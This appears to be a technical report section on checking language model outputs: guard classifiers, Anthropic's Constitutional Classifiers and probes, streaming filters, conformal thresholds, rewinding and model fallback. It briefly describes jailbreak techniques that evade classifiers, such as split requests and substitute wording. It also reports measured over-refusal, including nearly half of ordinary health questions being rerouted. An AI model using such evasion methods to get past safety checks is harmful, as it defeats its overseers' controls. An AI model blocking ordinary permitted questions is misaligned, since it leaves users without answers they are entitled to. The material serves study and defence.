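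The prompted models were also sensitive to the form of the question. Hu asked them to choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), then swapped the letters. On one set of items about everyday moral judgements, the swap reduced the share of bad items that OLMo-2-7B missed from 80% to 2%, but raised the share of good items it wrongly flagged from 3% to 73%.

Most of Hu's items are user prompts or statements, and a guard that handles those well can do much worse on model outputs. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts and on four small models' answers to them. WildGuard's F1 was 86.4% on prompts and 69.9% on answers. The best guard on answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 86.1%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.4%.

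Llama Guard 4 scored 62.9% on answers. A checker that rejected every answer would have scored 62%, since 45% of the answers were harmful. Small differences between guards mean little because the labels came mainly from a majority vote of three other language models, but the differences here are large.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. It cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests using ten chemical-weapons questions, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

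The system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 production conversations, or about 19 conversations. It also increased computation by 23.7%, and hardly any of that increase came from checking answers. The average request in Sharma and colleagues' estimate had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Both classifiers were the same size, so about 97% of the tokens they processed were input.

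The system's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service. The practical version was tested mainly with automated methods, and Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

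### Reading question and answer together

Further testing showed that two separate classifiers can miss some attacks. Some split a request into pieces that each look harmless. Others get the model to answer in substitute language that seems innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Detecting these attacks requires reading the pieces together, or the answer alongside the question, which neither classifier did.

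In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which examines the question together with the answer as the model writes it. This required no special training, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two-classifier system, since a larger model now had to process the answers as well.

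These attacks also tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The drop varies so much between methods that a better attack could probably avoid most of it.

### Cascades

A cascade saves computation by applying the expensive check only where a cheap one finds something suspicious. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

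$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first-stage classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If compute is proportional to size and $c_2 = 1$, the average compute per input is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so the obvious next step was to reduce the compute it used.

The first stage can have many false rejections because it doesn't block anything by itself. If it flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second stage rejects 1% of those, users see a false-rejection rate of only 0.1%. False acceptances accumulate, because a harmful answer gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% of harmful answers and the second misses 5% of what reaches it, the cascade misses 6.9%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the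 vast majority of attacks in their internal tests.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer second-stage model and better software, which would have cut compute by a factor of 3 on their own. The cascade design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, but its small first-stage classifiers only pick out content on topics such as biology and self-harm. A reasoning model then decides whether that content breaks the policy. This can still take a lot of computation, and in some recent launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total.

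### Probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A probe takes these numbers, which the generator has to compute anyway, and turns them into a score. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is linear, so it just multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + \beta, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

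Here $h_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, $w$ contains the weights, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score $z_t$ can be any number, and $p_t$ is that score converted into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

In training, the probe uses the average of the last $M = 16$ scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Without this smoothing, one odd token could block a harmless answer, and a 1,000-token answer would have 1,000 chances to be blocked this way. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10. The +10 alone corresponds to a probability above 99.99%, but the average score is −3.1, or about 4%. A harmful answer should score high on many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only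 one number.

Training has a further difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. A harmless answer could begin in exactly the same way. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% on such openings. The developers therefore weighted the training error at each token by

$$u_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

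A token with a smoothed score of +4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at −4. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless, but a large one for confidently flagging part of a harmless answer as harmful.

The probe did better than the first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one on about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the system, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

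The cost is tiny. In Cunningham and colleagues' worked example, the generator has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. That is roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe needs. However, a probe requires access to the generator's activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. Each probe also works with only one generator, so a new model needs a new probe.

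A probe's error rates can depend heavily on how it combines its scores across tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes examined only inputs, some around a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over the entire input missed 99% of these requests in very long prompts, because the average diluted the scores of the few suspicious tokens. A design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the requests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

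Its overall error was still slightly higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge (2.6% against 2.0%, on a measure that penalises false rejections of ordinary traffic most heavily), but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It was weakest on attacks that another model had rewritten to look natural, missing 42% of them, compared with 21% for Flash.

In a cascade of a probe and Flash, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash judges only the cases in between. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. The work led to the use of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

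### Combining the probe with a classifier

Anthropic's final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the final score is $1.10 - 1.35 = -0.25$. The classifier's score can thus outweigh a moderate alarm from the probe, but a strong alarm still counts even when the classifier detects no problem.

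Averaging helps only if the two checkers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different checkers ranked the same attack attempts. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the combinations look a little better than they would on new data. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably didn't matter much.

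They then had people attack each system. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
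| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025. However, the rebuilt version of that older system in the table's first row refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. None of these rates separates refusals of harmless requests from refusals of real attacks.

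The table doesn't establish that the final system is the most robust of the four, because the last two columns are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been only as good as the two-stage cascade, that chance would have been nearly 50%.

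The evidence is better for the move to exchange classifiers, which all three newer systems use in some form. Together they had 8 discoveries in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. If all four systems had been equally weak, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 discoveries by chance only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts were independent and the tests identical, but the guarded model was not the same in every test, and Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems.

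The attackers' skill also matters. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Deliberate misuse and ordinary errors

These attack tests all involve people trying to get dangerous help, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's case and with cyberattacks in Google's. They don't measure how well a classifier catches unprovoked errors, such as an invented reference, a garbled sentence or a sudden change of character. The discovery rates also can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary answers, because they count successes by people searching for weak points.

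If a harmful answer falls within the classifier's rules, it should be easier to catch when it arises by accident than when an attacker has disguised it. The classifier offers no protection against answers outside those rules. For example, Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier would let through a plan for a bank robbery, because its developers trained it to ignore other crimes, and it would also let through a wrong date.

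Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could extend their method to misbehaviour by the model itself, but they did not test this. The method looks suitable for some kinds of aberrant generation, such as garbled text or a break in character, because a developer could describe these, generate examples and train a classifier or probe on them. Factual errors are harder, because detecting them requires knowledge of the right answer.

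## When the check runs: delay, streaming and partial answers

Chat services usually *stream* their answers, displaying the text piece by piece as the model writes it, so the user can start reading almost at once. But if the system checks the whole answer before displaying any of it, the user waits longer for the first word. If it checks while the user is reading, it may flag a harmful sentence only after the user has read it.

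### Four arrangements

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 10 seconds, and each check takes half a second regardless of the text's length. Suppose also that tokens 101 to 125 form a harmful sentence that the checker recognises. The model finishes that sentence at 2.5 seconds.

- **Hold the whole answer.** Nothing appears for 10.5 seconds. The user never sees the harmful sentence, but the model has written another 375 tokens after it for nothing.
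- **Hold a short buffer.** The system collects 25 tokens, checks them while the model writes the next 25, and then displays them. The first text appears after 1 second and a good answer is complete after 10.5. The system stops the bad answer at 3 seconds, before displaying the harmful sentence.
- **Show first and withdraw later.** The first word appears immediately. With a single check at the end, the harmful sentence stays on the screen for 8 seconds. If the system checks each 25-token chunk in the background, this falls to half a second.
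- **Check step by step.** The checker updates its score after every token or reasoning step, and the system stops the model when the score crosses a threshold. At 50 tokens a second, a check on every token has 20 milliseconds, so a half-second check is far too slow. A probe is fast enough, but the alarm may come partway through the harmful sentence, after its first words have appeared.

A short buffer helps only if the checker processes chunks as fast as the model generates them. The model finishes a 10-token chunk every 0.2 seconds, so running 50 half-second checks one after another would delay the end of the answer to 25.2 seconds. To reduce this delay, the operator can run several checks at once or use larger chunks.

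Withdrawing text removes it from the screen, but the user may already have read it. Withdrawal also doesn't help if another program has already acted on the text.

### What Azure and Bedrock offer

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service, describes two modes. By default, Azure buffers the text, filters it and releases it in chunks. In Asynchronous Filter mode, it sends every token immediately and runs the filters in the background.

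In the asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters to a token, that is 250 tokens, or 5 seconds of writing in the example above. Microsoft warns that users may see harmful content in the meantime and strongly recommends that developers add their own way to redact it. In the guide's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The application receives the opening words before it receives a notice that the filter has found protected text in a stretch of almost 1,000 characters.

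Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. In both modes, the customer pays for the tokens the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode scans every chunk before the user sees it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once the scan finds a problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information, and the guide gives no limit on how late it may detect a problem.

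AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks for Bedrock's agents, which is about a quarter of a second of writing in the example. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a product that passes model outputs to Amazon's filters, explains that a smaller buffer allows quicker rejection but may require more calls to the filter.

Both companies make the safer mode the default, but developers have a reason to change it. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, describes Azure's streaming as slow and in big chunks. It passes on users' advice to switch to the Asynchronous Filter. A developer who follows this advice also gives up the check that runs before text is displayed.

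### Why unfinished text is harder to judge

Unless a system holds the whole answer until it has been checked, it has to judge incomplete text. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, and the rest of the sentence could supply them or turn into a refusal. One label for the whole answer is a poor guide to its opening, as with Anthropic's probe.

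A checker can be trained to find the point at which text has already become harmful, or to predict whether a partial answer will become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues train theirs to predict. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models write four continuations each. A safety model scores each of the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the average becomes the training target. If 12 of the completed answers score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the original answer ended harmlessly.

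In their tests on six sets of outputs, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 83.6% when it judged complete answers. Its streaming version, which judges partial text, scored 80.4%. The forecasting model scored 81.9%, recovering about half of the loss.

In a separate test on 813 unsafe answers, the forecasting model flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. However, in 91% of the examples the first sentence of the answer was already unsafe, so the test provides little evidence about answers that start well and turn harmful later.

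Each additional check also adds a chance of stopping a good answer by mistake. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of partial texts at random, it would stop about 18% of the good answers it checked 20 times. Anthropic's probe addresses this problem with smoothing, while Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm only after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how checkers trained to judge complete answers perform on partial ones. On a test set whose answers include the model's reasoning, WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4% when it judged each answer once, at the end. When it judged the growing text after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. This may well be because a model reasoning about a dangerous request discusses the danger before it refuses.

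Their own checker, which they trained on partial answers, works with a one-sentence buffer. Across five test sets, it caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The share of safe answers wrongly flagged ranged from under 5% to 15.2%, depending on the test set. *FreoStream* (2026) also lists blocking sensitive but harmless text as a common fault of streaming checkers.

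When a user has asked for something harmful, a checker can often judge the answer early. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a checker on answers with a label for every word. After reading an average of 18% of the tokens, it was nearly as accurate as checkers that read everything, with a macro F1 (the average of the scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 0.95. But only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in their data came from harmless requests. The checker also reads the request, so it may do worse on an unprovoked failure, where the request gives no warning.

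### CRC Monitor: a threshold with a guarantee

A streaming checker that returns a score needs a threshold, and repeated checking makes it hard to predict how many good answers a given threshold will stop. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold with *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that limits the average rate of a chosen error. The resulting system is called CRC Monitor.

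After each step $t$, a checker gives a score $s_t$, such as its estimated probability that the answer is good. The system raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$, the operator collects labelled answers and records the scores at every step. If $n$ of these answers are good and $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of them that would have set off an alarm, the rule is to take the highest $\lambda$ for which

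$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable rate of false rejection. The extra $1/(n+1)$ is a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

With 99 good answers and a limit of 5%, the formula allows four false rejections. The operator records the lowest score each good answer reached and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest of these. Because the calculation uses each answer's lowest score, it already accounts for the repeated checks. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 good answers, and with exactly 999 the formula would allow no false rejections.

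The guarantee holds on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a worse threshold. With 99 examples and a 5% limit, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 9%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that limits this chance directly, but its threshold is lower and catches fewer bad answers.

In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved maths problems while a 7-billion-parameter model scored each step. The comparison was with e-valuator, a more complex method that uses the whole history of scores. The paper plots the results, and *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a newsletter article, gives figures for a 20% limit on false rejections:

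| Material | Bad answers caught: CRC Monitor | e-valuator | Average point of alarm: CRC Monitor | e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful single answers | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the checker. A model trained to judge partial text from the same dataset checked the single answers, while Llama Guard, without special training, checked the conversations. The average alarm time in that row also covers only the conversations that each method caught, so CRC Monitor's alarms may be earlier because it caught mainly the obvious ones.

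A 20% limit is also high for a model that is usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems. Out of 1,000 answers, CRC Monitor would stop 75 of the 100 wrong ones and up to 180 of the 900 right ones. If it stopped all 180, the failure rate among released answers would fall from 10% to 3.4%, but 71% of the alarms would be false.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the checker with the lowest token probability in each step, which the generator computes anyway. The share of Mistral's wrong answers caught at a 30% limit then fell from over 90% to about 50%.

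The guarantee covers only false rejections, so a system can meet it without catching any bad answers. An operator can apply the method to false acceptances instead, but then cannot control how many good answers it stops. In either case, the labelled examples must come from the same distribution as the live traffic. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that a shift in the data voids such guarantees. A new generator, a new group of users or a new jailbreak could cause such a shift.

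### Rewinding instead of starting again

When a step-by-step checker finds a fault, the system can delete the last few tokens and draw again from there instead of discarding the whole answer. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the saving with a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability when the only acceptable output is a row of 20 zeros. Drawing complete strings until one passes takes about 21 million tokens on average. If a perfect checker rejects each wrong digit immediately, the average falls to 40 tokens.

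Real checkers often notice a mistake only some time after its cause, so Botta and colleagues let the system go back several tokens. They set a maximum number of rewinds $Q$ and a rewind length $B$:

1. Draw the next token at random and add it to the text.
2. Ask the checker whether the text so far can still become a good answer.
3. If the checker says no and rewinds remain, delete the last $B$ tokens and use up one rewind.
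4. Fill the $B$ empty places with the generator's most probable token each time, then return to random drawing.
5. Stop at the end of the answer or at the length limit.

Step 4 returns the text to more familiar wording, where the generator makes fewer mistakes. But it also makes the generator repeat any faulty tokens that were already the most probable ones, so rewinding is better suited to errors caused by unlucky sampling than to errors the generator makes persistently.

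Botta and colleagues first tested a small model trained to complete strings of balanced brackets. They collected unfinished strings where the model had got the next token wrong. When the model continued from these strings again, it succeeded 33% of the time. Deleting the last token before continuing raised this only to 37%, but deleting the last eight raised it to 79%, which suggests that the trouble usually began several tokens before the visible error.

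On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, rewinding four tokens at a time, up to four times, cut errors from 462 to 200. With top-p sampling, which already excludes unlikely tokens, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to 179.

They then had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, write test cases for a simple Python function. The checker was a probe on the model's activations. The table gives the share of the 800 requested test cases that were correct and different from one another:

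| Method | Correct and distinct |
|---|---|
| No checker | 66.0% |
| Random checker, 4 rewinds of 4 tokens | 66.3% |
| Trained checker, 4 rewinds of 4 tokens | 71.4% |
| Trained checker, 10 rewinds of 4 tokens | 69.2% |
| Trained checker, 4 rewinds of 10 tokens | 62.2% |

More rewinding did not help, and longer rewinds gave worse results than using no checker. Botta and colleagues suspect that needless rewinding makes the generator rewrite correct text, which gives it new chances to make mistakes. Consistent with this, the system did better when it rewound only if the checker's estimate of the chance that the text was correct was below 10%, rather than below 50%. The standard errors are between 1 and 5 percentage points, so most of these differences are uncertain. The benefit of rewinding is clearer at a temperature of 1.2, where the generator makes more random mistakes and rewinding raised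 the score from 27% to 44%.

### Rewinding with an imperfect checker

Small errors in a step-by-step checker can add up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a generator that writes the letters a, b and c at random. An answer is good if it contains no c, so a's and b's should be equally common in good answers. Suppose the checker always recognises a c but scores any text ending in a 10% too high. If the system uses these scores to decide which letters to keep, each letter is an a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. In 10,000 letters, that gives about 5,238 a's instead of the expected 5,000, a gap of nearly five standard deviations. Every answer still passes the final check because it contains no c, but the system hardly ever produces one with a typical mix of a's and b's.

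Their remedy, VGB, decides at random whether to rewind. Let $\hat V$ be the checker's estimate of how likely a partial text is to end well. Half the time, for technical reasons, the system stays where it is. Otherwise it either deletes the last token, with weight $\hat V$ of the current text, or adds a token, with weight equal to that token's probability times $\hat V$ of the longer text. If the current text scores 0.6 and its possible continuations also average 0.6, going back and going forward are equally likely. If the continuations average only 0.2, the earlier score was too high, and the chance that a move goes back rises to 75%.

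Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this stops the errors from accumulating. If every score is within a constant factor of the truth and the check on the complete answer is exact, the distribution of finished answers can come as close as desired to the right one, however long the answers are. They also prove a weaker guarantee for checkers that are accurate only on average and have no exact final check.

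The method is slow because the number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with its square in an improved version. For 500 tokens, that is 125 million moves or 250,000, ignoring constant factors. Treating each sentence as one step makes these numbers far smaller, but each forward move then requires writing a whole sentence.

The measured gains are modest so far. When a small Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB's output lengths were closer to the correct distribution than those of a method that only moves forward, with an error of 70 against 92. The two methods were about equal on the mix of data types and on variety.

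Rewinding also limits what a service can stream, because the user should not see text that the system may still delete. In Botta and colleagues' algorithm, a token is final once it is more than $B$ places behind the newest one. With $B = 4$, a buffer of four tokens is enough, which delays the text by less than a tenth of a second at 50 tokens a second. VGB can go all the way back to the first token, so a service that used it would have to hold the whole answer until it is finished.

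## What happens when a check fires

When a check fires, a system can rewind or redraw, both of which let the same model try again. It can also refuse, ask for a revision, hand the request to a different model, or ask a person to decide. The best choice depends largely on whether the same failure would happen again.

| Response | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Requests that no available model should answer | After a false rejection, the user gets nothing |
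| Redraw from the same model | Occasional failures | Persistent failures come back |
| Revise with feedback | Faults that the checker can describe, such as a missing field in a form | A revision can spoil a correct draft |
| Hand over to another model | Persistent failures that the second model does not share | The second model is usually weaker or dearer |
| Ask a person | Rare decisions with serious consequences | People are slow and lose concentration |

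### Another draw or another model

Suppose a service receives 100 requests. For 95 of them, each draft has a 1% chance of being bad, and for the other five the chance is 95%. Overall, 5.7% of first drafts are bad. If the checker makes no mistakes, 83% of the first drafts it rejects come from the five difficult requests, so a redraw after a rejection fails 79% of the time. After two rejections in a row, there is a 99.8% chance that the request is one of the difficult five, and each further redraw has only about a 5% chance of being good.

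A second model can do better than the first on rejected requests even if it is worse overall. If 10% of its drafts are bad and its failures are unrelated to the first model's, it fails on only 10% of the rejected requests, compared with 79% for a redraw from the first model. The failures can be unrelated because a false belief or a trained-in habit, such as Whisper's invented speaker names, is specific to one model's weights.

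The advantage shrinks if both models fail on the same requests. If the second model also always fails on four of the five difficult requests, it fails on about two-thirds of the rejected requests.

### Revision and human review

Claude Code's *auto mode* combines revision with human review. A separate classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks risky ones, according to The Decoder. After a block, the model looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

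However, people are not a reliable last resort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which an outside company replaced one routine permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. They caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 that auto mode missed, the testers caught six.

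They also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who sees only the few cases that an automatic check can't settle might pay closer attention, but the test didn't measure that.

### Claude's fallback, step by step

The best-documented example of handing requests to another model is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for selected partners, plus extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead.

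Anthropic chose Opus because it can do less in the restricted fields, so its answer would be less useful to an attacker, not because it makes fewer mistakes. In its launch post, Anthropic argues that users have a far better experience with an answer from Opus than with an outright refusal.

A block can come before the model has produced any output or partway through the answer. When other companies' software uses the model through its programming interface (API), a block arrives as a normal response marked as a refusal, not as an error, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response usually names one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or other harms.

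After a block, Anthropic's own apps automatically retry on another model. If a user turns this off, a block pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or picks another model. API developers have to turn the retry on. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for the category or name up to three models to try in order.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity. The developer guide recommends no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so those requests stay refused under the default settings. The fallback model also has safeguards and may refuse. If that model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal.

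If the block comes before any output, the second model gets the original request. If it comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model also gets the text written so far and continues from there. It doesn't get the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. Without streaming, the system drops the partial answer and the second model starts over.

A streamed answer can therefore start with one model and finish with another. This avoids withdrawing text the user has already read, but the second model has to continue from any mistake in the first part. Chakrabarti's results on runs of fabrications suggest this could matter. Anthropic's documentation gives no figures for the quality of these joined answers.

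In the apps, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. In the API, the response names that model, a marker shows where one model took over from the other, and a usage record lists every attempt. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that, at launch, a streamed response had no marker if the block came before any output, so a developer had to check the usage record.

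### Who pays for a blocked attempt

Anthropic charges for each model's attempt separately. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the output already streamed, then for the second model's answer at that model's rates.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for blocks that came before any output. It now charges for them in three categories: biology, development of competing models, and extraction of reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they had few false rejections as of September 2026. Blocks before any output are still free for cybersecurity and other harms.

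The charge also applies when a request is blocked by mistake. At Fable 5's launch price of \$10 per million input tokens, a biologist who sent an uncached 100,000-token document and was wrongly blocked before Fable 5 began to answer would pay \$1 for the blocked request, plus the cost of the Opus answer.

Switching models in a long conversation would also be expensive without a special credit. Services keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a *cache*, so that they don't process the whole text again at every turn. Each model needs its own cache, so switching means creating a new one. According to Bricken and colleagues, creating a cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long it lasts, and reading one costs 10% of the normal price.

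If all 100,000 tokens of a conversation are in Fable's cache, moving them to Opus would cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary Opus input tokens. Anthropic's fallback credit reduces this to the equivalent of 10,000. Anthropic's built-in retry tools apply it automatically. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers who write their own retry have to claim it within five minutes.

### Why later turns stay with the fallback

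For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, if they also have fallback switched on. This avoids a wasted attempt on each turn, because the blocked text is still in the conversation and Fable's classifiers would probably block every later turn too. To identify the conversation, the API stores a hash (a short code computed from the conversation so far) instead of the messages themselves. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

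Staying on the weaker model after a block saves time and money if the block was correct, but a false rejection does more harm, because one harmless question about a virus can move the rest of a conversation to that model. The effect can be large in long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, hit a block and stayed on Opus 4.8 to the end. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

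### Blocks caused by the request or by the answer

Fable 5's classifiers can react to a request or to the model's output. Public figures on blocking often combine the two, but a block caused by the request happens before the model has written anything, so it is not evidence that the model would have given a bad answer.

Whether a redraw can help also depends on what caused the block. If the request caused it, the classifier will receive the same text again and almost certainly block it again. If the answer caused it, a new draft might pass, although drafts for the same request often cover the same material. According to the developer guide, sending a refused request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal.

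A check can fire on something the user didn't type, because the classifiers also check files, search results, stored memories and anything else the model reads. A check could therefore block an agent in the middle of a harmless task because the agent opened a web page about malware.

Anthropic's launch post says that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Neither that figure nor the Terminal-Bench figure separates blocks before an answer from blocks during one, but an outside study of health questions counted the two separately.

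### Ordinary health questions

In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues put 500 questions to Fable 5 through its website between June 9 and 12 of that year. They took the first 500 in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a public set of 3,173 health questions of the kind people type into search engines. They asked each question once, in a new chat with default settings. Two reviewers recorded whether a fallback notice appeared before any answer, and a third settled the 26 cases where they disagreed.

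| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouted before any answer | 243 | 48.6% |
| Cut off partway through the answer | 21 | 4.2% |
| Answered in full by Fable 5 | 236 | 47.2% |

Most interruptions (92%) came before the answer began. Adiniaev and colleagues were more worried about the other 8%, because a medical answer that stops partway may leave out an important caveat.

Certain words were strongly associated with rerouting. Fable 5 rerouted 27 of 30 questions containing "cancer", 21 of 22 with "survive", 47 of 54 with "cured" and all ten with "spread". It rarely or never rerouted questions with "pain", "stop" or "how do I know". It rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" to Opus but answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" It answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips but rerouted the same question about low blood pressure.

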